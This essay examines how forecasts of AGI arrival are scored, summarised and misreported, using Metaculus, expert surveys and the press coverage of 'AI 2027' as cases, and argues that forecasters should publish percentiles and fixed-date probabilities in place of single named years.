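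*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, which raised this problem, compared it to an election. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote does not mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. One of the report's authors at first defended the wording, arguing that a panel's later judgement is a legitimate way to settle a question with no objective answer. That may justify the question, but it doesn't turn the answers into probabilities. By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected both the report and the announcement to describe the 23% as a share of panellists. However, the old version was already circulating, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeated the "23% chance" in a blog post that month.

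### How Metaculus collects and scores curves

Metaculus is a forecasting website where anyone can register and answer questions about future events. When the answer is a date, users enter a whole probability curve, so nobody has to guess one from three points. They set the curve's centre and width with sliders and can combine several humps. The site's community forecast averages users' latest curves, with more weight on recent ones, so unlike a survey from 2023 it can change quickly after news.

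Each question has a first and last date, and many let users put some of their probability after the last date. That probability is recorded as a single total, which covers every later date as well as "never". If a question ends in 2100 and the pooled curve has 15% after that, the 80th percentile has a date but the 90th is just "after 2100".

Metaculus scores forecasts with a logarithmic rule. For a date question, the score depends on the logarithm of the probability density that a user gave to the date on which the milestone arrived. If it arrives after the last date, the score depends on the size of the lump. A simple yes-or-no case shows why this encourages honesty. Someone who believes an event has probability *p* and reports *q* can expect a score of

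*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)

The expected score is highest when *q* equals *p*, so exaggerating or hedging lowers it. A forecast of 0% for something that happens would receive an infinite penalty, so practical systems don't allow forecasts of 0%. A single named year can't be scored this way, because it doesn't include the forecaster's probability for any date.

Even forecasts that score well depend on how the question defines AGI. Metaculus's best-known AGI question requires one system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assemble a complicated model car, and do well on a broad knowledge test and a set of programming problems. Assembling the car requires robotics, but none of the four tests requires anything close to the full automation of labor. As of early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* placed the central estimates of prediction markets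 in the 2030s. Writers often count Metaculus as a prediction market. Those estimates are well before the survey's 2047, but people were answering different questions at different times.

### Testing the forecasts against events

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 20% chance happen about a fifth of the time. AGI will arrive at most once, so nobody can measure calibration from that event alone, but the same people have also forecast nearer milestones.

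The most striking miss was in mathematics. AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 researchers again in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that their median date for AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem that same September, though formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The 2023 survey had put this 27 years away, around 2050, so the expected date had moved slightly later less than two years before the apparent solution.

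The median was wrong by almost 28 years, but how badly the forecast failed depends on the probability it gave to arrival by 2026. With a median wait of 30 years, a lognormal curve with a sigma of 1 gives about a 0.2% chance of arrival within the first 21 months, while one with a sigma of 2 gives about 8%. Arrival that early would be very strong evidence against a forecaster with the narrower curve but only moderate evidence against one with the wider curve.

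Other forecasts were less far off. In 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, with the top quartile at 81% and the bottom at 30%. Counting help from AI made this milestone easier to reach. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who also joined the panel, gave AI only a 7% chance of success by December 2027 and now calls that estimate "woefully off". Under a logarithmic scoring rule, a 7% forecast for an event that happens scores −2.7, compared with −0.7 for a 50% forecast.

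Todd also checked five forecasts that he had made with ranges. Three outcomes were inside his intervals, and both misses were much too slow:

- **FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics.** He expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.
- **LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test.** He expected 23% by the end of 2026, and AI had reached 53% a year before that.

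Todd's hits were on the length of software tasks that AI can complete, the share of work tasks done with AI's help, and AI companies' revenue. The task length and revenue forecasts were for the end of 2026, so in October he could only judge that they were on course.

Three hits in five would not be unusual for a calibrated forecaster, who would get three or fewer about 26% of the time if these were 80% intervals and the outcomes were independent. The direction of the misses is more informative, especially as other groups made the same mistake. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters (people with an exceptional record on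 earlier questions) and 3 for the public. By Todd's account, AI had reached 3 hours before the end of April.

Pooled forecasts have not always underestimated AI progress. AI Digest surveyed people at the start of 2025 on how AI would progress that year. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* found that their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth, and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

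Adding more people to a pool does little about mistakes that they share. If each of *n* forecasters has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten people's forecasts reduces the error variance to 55% of one person's, and averaging a thousand reduces it only to about 50%. Errors about AI are probably correlated, since most forecasters start from the same recent trends. Todd attributes many of his underestimates of progress to not knowing, in early 2025, whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, and progress then followed the new one.

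## How named years are misread, and what to publish instead

Kokotajlo publishes his timelines as full probability curves for several levels of AI, and Ord praises him in Forethought's essay for being extremely transparent about them. In January 2026, newspapers still reported these timelines as a single date that had moved later.

### How 2027 got into the title

When Kokotajlo and Lifland started drafting *AI 2027* in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, when the story was far along. Lifland told AXRP that moving its main events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so the authors made few changes. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, published with the launch in April 2025, explained that the story stayed in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's modal year, "and because it would be annoying to change". Lifland's median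 for AGI was 2031.

Readers of the announcement could therefore have learned that 2027 was not the median, but the scenario's introduction was less clear. Kokotajlo and colleagues called the story their "best guess" and said their goal was "predictive accuracy". They say they stressed their uncertainty several times in the original text, but they did not add the note about modes and medians until 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

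That same month Kokotajlo wrote on X that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that the group's timelines had been longer than 2027 even when the scenario was published. He gave his current estimate as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". At the end of December the group released the AI Futures Model, and reporters noticed that its dates were later than 2027.

### The January 2026 reports

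The AI Futures Project replied with a list of corrections to articles in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc and other outlets. It objected first to the suggestion that its members had ever been confident about 2027. The clearest example is Inc's article, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), which opens by claiming that Kokotajlo predicted the end of the world for April 2027. Even in the scenario, AI is close to automating all coding in early 2027, superintelligence arrives that December, and humanity dies in 2030, three years after Inc's date and in only one of the two endings.

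The same complaint seems harsh on the Guardian, whose report the Irish Examiner appears to have reprinted. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* says that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had longer timelines. Its real fault is that it later compares 2027 with a new date of 2034 for superintelligence.

Those two dates are different statistics. The scenario's 2027 was close to a mode, while the new model's displayed date came from a single run with every parameter at its median. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* has the same mismatch. It correctly calls 2027 the "most likely year" for automated coding and quotes Kokotajlo's "around 2030". It then gives 2034 as the revised prediction for superintelligence and describes a delay of about three years. These figures are inconsistent,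 because three years after the scenario's December 2027 would be the end of 2030, not 2034.

The model's website used Lifland's parameters by default, but several newspapers presented the result as Kokotajlo's view. A label beside the graphs gave Lifland's name, but Lifland thinks journalists chose Kokotajlo because he is the more prominent of the two. The group has since made Kokotajlo's parameters the default.

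Comparing like with like gives a much smaller change. The table again takes a bare year to mean the middle of that year.

| Comparison | April 2025 | January 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's modal year for AGI | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2½ years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | about 3½ years |
| Superintelligence in the scenario and in the new model's displayed run | December 2027 | 2034 | about 6½ years |

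The forecasts had moved later, so "delayed" was fair, but the newspapers' dates made the delay look more than twice as long as the change in Kokotajlo's median.

The group accepted some of the blame. It called the comparison of modes with medians wrong but "tricky", because "we didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently". It then published both men's medians as far back as it could trace them. Kokotajlo's had moved from about 2070 in 2018 to 2030 in November 2020 and 2027 in December 2022, then later to the end of 2030. That last shift of about three and a half years looks unremarkable beside the earlier move of four decades in the other direction, but the group had not yet published this history when the newspapers reported a delay.

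The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of the scenario, wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that even Kokotajlo now thought AGI would probably not arrive this decade. That is a reasonable reading of Kokotajlo's median of December 2030. But Marcus also wrote that AGI "ain't actually coming in 2027", which doesn't follow. According to Lifland, Kokotajlo gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 at the time.

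### The update of November 2026

The forecasts soon moved earlier again. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasts changed little in August. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues published an update headlined "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

The text under the headline calls the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 only "likely", and assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. The 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 is presumably the span of the forecasters' separate estimates, so at least one of them may think TED-AI probably won't arrive by then. Their methods for dating the superhuman researcher also give different dates. The AI Futures Model, restricted to runs in which AI is already speeding up progress 1.7-fold, has a median of February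 2027. Extrapolating from how much faster AI company staff say they work gives mid-2028.

None of this uncertainty is in the headline. The words "After All" may also lead readers to judge the group by a named year, even though the group had spent January explaining that the year was never a firm prediction.

Twelve days later, Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, gave the 35–65% figure accurately and then condensed it to "In short, they predict superintelligence in 2027." The range appears one sentence earlier, so this is a loose summary more than a false report. But anyone who repeats only the short version turns roughly even odds into a prediction and drops the assumption about a slowdown.

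The short version also replaces TED-AI with superintelligence. Many writers use that word loosely, but Lifland's definition sets a higher bar than TED-AI, requiring a superintelligence to surpass the best human by twice the gap between the best human and the median one. The difference would matter little if superintelligence followed TED-AI within months, but Tadepalli's first objection concerns the steps between milestones. The evidence behind the update, METR's report on Anthropic, covers only the automation of AI research. Going from there to AI that beats experts in every field may depend on data that AI companies don't have and can't collect quickly.

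The range already reflects less confidence in TED-AI than in a superhuman researcher, so the two sides are somewhat closer than they appear in the summary. A forecaster who gave TED-AI a 35% chance could honestly have used Tadepalli's title.

In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, expressed the same update as a probability. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and worried that some people had started to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. A single year could not have supported his practical conclusion that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when nothing happens in 2027.

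### Ord's argument against a single number

Ord, writing before the November update, makes three complaints about single-number timelines, one of which is that people misread them. Forecasters may mean a median, but Ord thinks almost everyone would take "4 years" to mean something like three to five years, and would treat a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining". He doesn't test this claim, but the January coverage fits it. TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) calls the forecast a deadline in its title, and the complaints began before the named year arrived.

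When a named year passes without the predicted event, people also write off the forecaster, and often the forecaster's whole community. Ord expected some of this "come 2027", because so many outlets had reported an illustrative scenario as a sharp prediction. The November headline could make this worse. If TED-AI has a 35–65% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, it has the same range of chances of not arriving by then, and critics could say the group missed the same year twice.

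Ord's last complaint is about planning, and it would hold even if every reader understood medians. Someone who acts as though the most likely period is certain can't hedge against an early arrival or use the extra time if AI comes late. Suppose a funder has projects that each help only if transformative AI arrives in a particular period, and that quadrupling a project's budget doubles its value. On Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve, the chances of arrival were 28%, 35% and 13% in successive presidential terms, and 24% after that. If spending the whole budget on the right period has a value of 1, spending it all on the most likely term has an expected value of 0.35. Under these assumptions, the best split is proportional to the squares of the probabilities (about 28%, 44%, 6% and 21% of the money), and its expected value is 0.52, about 50% more than spending everything on a single term.

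The same reasoning applies to an individual's choice of work. Ord gives transformative AI only about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. A book takes about five years to have an effect, so another book by him would probably be in time, although he once thought it would not be. Founding a research field and training students are also slow to have an effect, and a person who plans on "2028" would rule out all three.

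Ord warns that a broad distribution can also be abused. A minister who hears that experts find any date from next year to mid-century credible may pick one that requires no action. Ord compares this to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

### The case for naming a year

Lifland defends *AI 2027* by arguing that vague claims are easier to get right but less useful. A dated, detailed story gives people something specific to disagree with. It also reaches readers who would never study a probability curve, and Lifland thinks many of them moved in the right direction, towards taking seriously that AI "could happen quickly". He concedes that the title made people focus on timelines more than the authors expected, and that some fixated on 2027 exactly. He had also hoped that people who disagreed would write more good alternative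 scenarios.

Detail does make a forecast easier to check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what happened, which would have been impossible in February 2026 if the scenario had given only a curve for TED-AI. It found that quantitative measures had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace, and a preliminary update in July raised this to about 75%. The scenario's rapid takeoff, from automated coding to superintelligence, takes up 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those waits by 0.65 puts the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029, and dividing by 0.75 puts it between August 2027 and December 2028. This calculation ignores both AI's growing contribution to research and the slower growth in computing power that the authors expect.

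However, the story's many smaller predictions made this possible, and the year in the title contributed nothing. Such a story also isn't simply the most likely future. Lifland points out that if each month has a 3% chance of some extraordinary event, a writer who always picks the likeliest outcome will never include one. Yet the chance of at least one over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027 would be 63%. The authors therefore had to include details they considered individually improbable, which critics could then single out.

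The opposite fault is a curve so wide that hardly anything would count against it. Ord's comes close, with an 80% interval almost a century long. A logarithmic score penalises width. If AI arrives near the middle of two curves, one twice as wide as the other, the wider curve has about half the density there and scores about 0.69 lower. But nobody can apply this penalty until AI arrives, which is a good reason to ask forecasters with wide curves for nearer-term predictions as well, without asking them for a narrower curve than they believe.

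Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to supply such predictions for a company that had given only a date. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most fields. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt turned this into three tests:

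- AI can do essentially all AI research and development without human help.
- In most scientific fields, it can do almost all the research at a given company that people could do remotely.
- It can do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs, though there may not be enough computing power to do them all at once.

Greenblatt would count the prediction as false if AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027. He also worked backwards to milestones for 2026 by compressing the timeline in *AI 2027* to 60% of its length. On that schedule, AI would make research engineers about five times as fast by September 2026 and automate their work almost completely by December.

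Greenblatt had to guess what probability Anthropic gave its forecast. "We expect" sounds like more than 50%, but other statements from Anthropic use "could", which may mean only a substantial chance. He settled on about 50%, and in autumn 2025 put his own estimate at about 6%. A miss would therefore be about 1.9 times (0.94/0.50) as likely on Greenblatt's view as on Anthropic's. That is weak evidence, though someone who knew only the date would probably treat it as a refutation. A hit would favour Anthropic's view by more than eight to one (0.50/0.06).

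It can be hard to tell whether even a numerical milestone has been reached. Tadepalli reports that in informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff put the speed-up from AI at up to 12-fold, well past Greenblatt's fivefold milestone, but he considers such figures implausible. OpenAI asked its researchers how much computing power or staff they would give up to keep using its latest AI instead of an older model, and Tadepalli calculates from their answers a speed-up of only about 1.3-fold. The companies and questions differ, but the results are so far apart that a forecaster would have to specify the measurement in advance.

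### One forecast in several formats

Forecasters can publish something between a bare year and a full curve. The table shows Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast for TED-AI in five formats, along with what a reader could infer about its median from each. Where the format doesn't give the median, the last column assumes a lognormal distribution for the wait from January 2026, with a sigma between 0.25 and 2 if nothing else determines the width.

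| Format | The forecast | Median a reader could infer |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 2028 (mode) or 2030 (median) | Only if the forecaster names the statistic |
| Chance by a fixed date | 28% by January 2029 | Anywhere from mid-2029 to late 2035 |
| Two points | 28% by January 2029, 76% by January 2037 | Mid-2031 |
| Three percentiles | 10% in 2027, 50% by December 2030, 90% after 2050 | December 2030 |
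| Full curve | A probability for every date | December 2030 |

Adamczewski's advice to give a 20% date and an 80% date is attractive because two points do surprisingly well, with an error of about half a year, and leave no central date for headline writers to single out. They do worse at the far end, where the lognormal curve through them reaches 90% in about 2045, whereas Kokotajlo's reached it only after 2050.

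Three percentiles fix that by stating the late date outright. They also let readers estimate the probabilities for dates in between fairly well. For example, a lognormal curve through the median and a 10th percentile in mid-2027 gives about a 30% probability by January 2029, close to the actual 28%. A reporter may still quote only the median.

A probability by a fixed date tells readers the least about the whole forecast, but it is the most useful format for a decision with a deadline, such as what a government should do before its term ends. It is also easy to score when the date comes. Readers can work out all the other formats from the full curve, but its most visible feature is its peak, the mode.

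Three percentiles and the chance by one fixed date therefore seem the best choice for most published forecasts, with the full curve available to anyone who wants it. They fit in a sentence: "There is a 10% chance of this by 2027, an even chance by the end of 2030, and a 10% chance that it takes until after 2050 or never happens." That sentence should also state the milestone and any condition. Listeners who can't use a curve can still be given a range instead of a single year. Ord imagines a policymaker summing up the same curve in conversation as "it could be next year, or it could be 6 presidential terms from now".

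An update should give the old and new values of the same statistic together. Kokotajlo put the chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027 at about 20% in early 2026, and his group gave a range of 35–65% in November. Some of the rise may come from the decision in August to assume the fastest feasible progress. Even so, a reader who saw both figures would know that 2027 had become more likely, and would not think the group had abandoned the year in January and returned to it in November.
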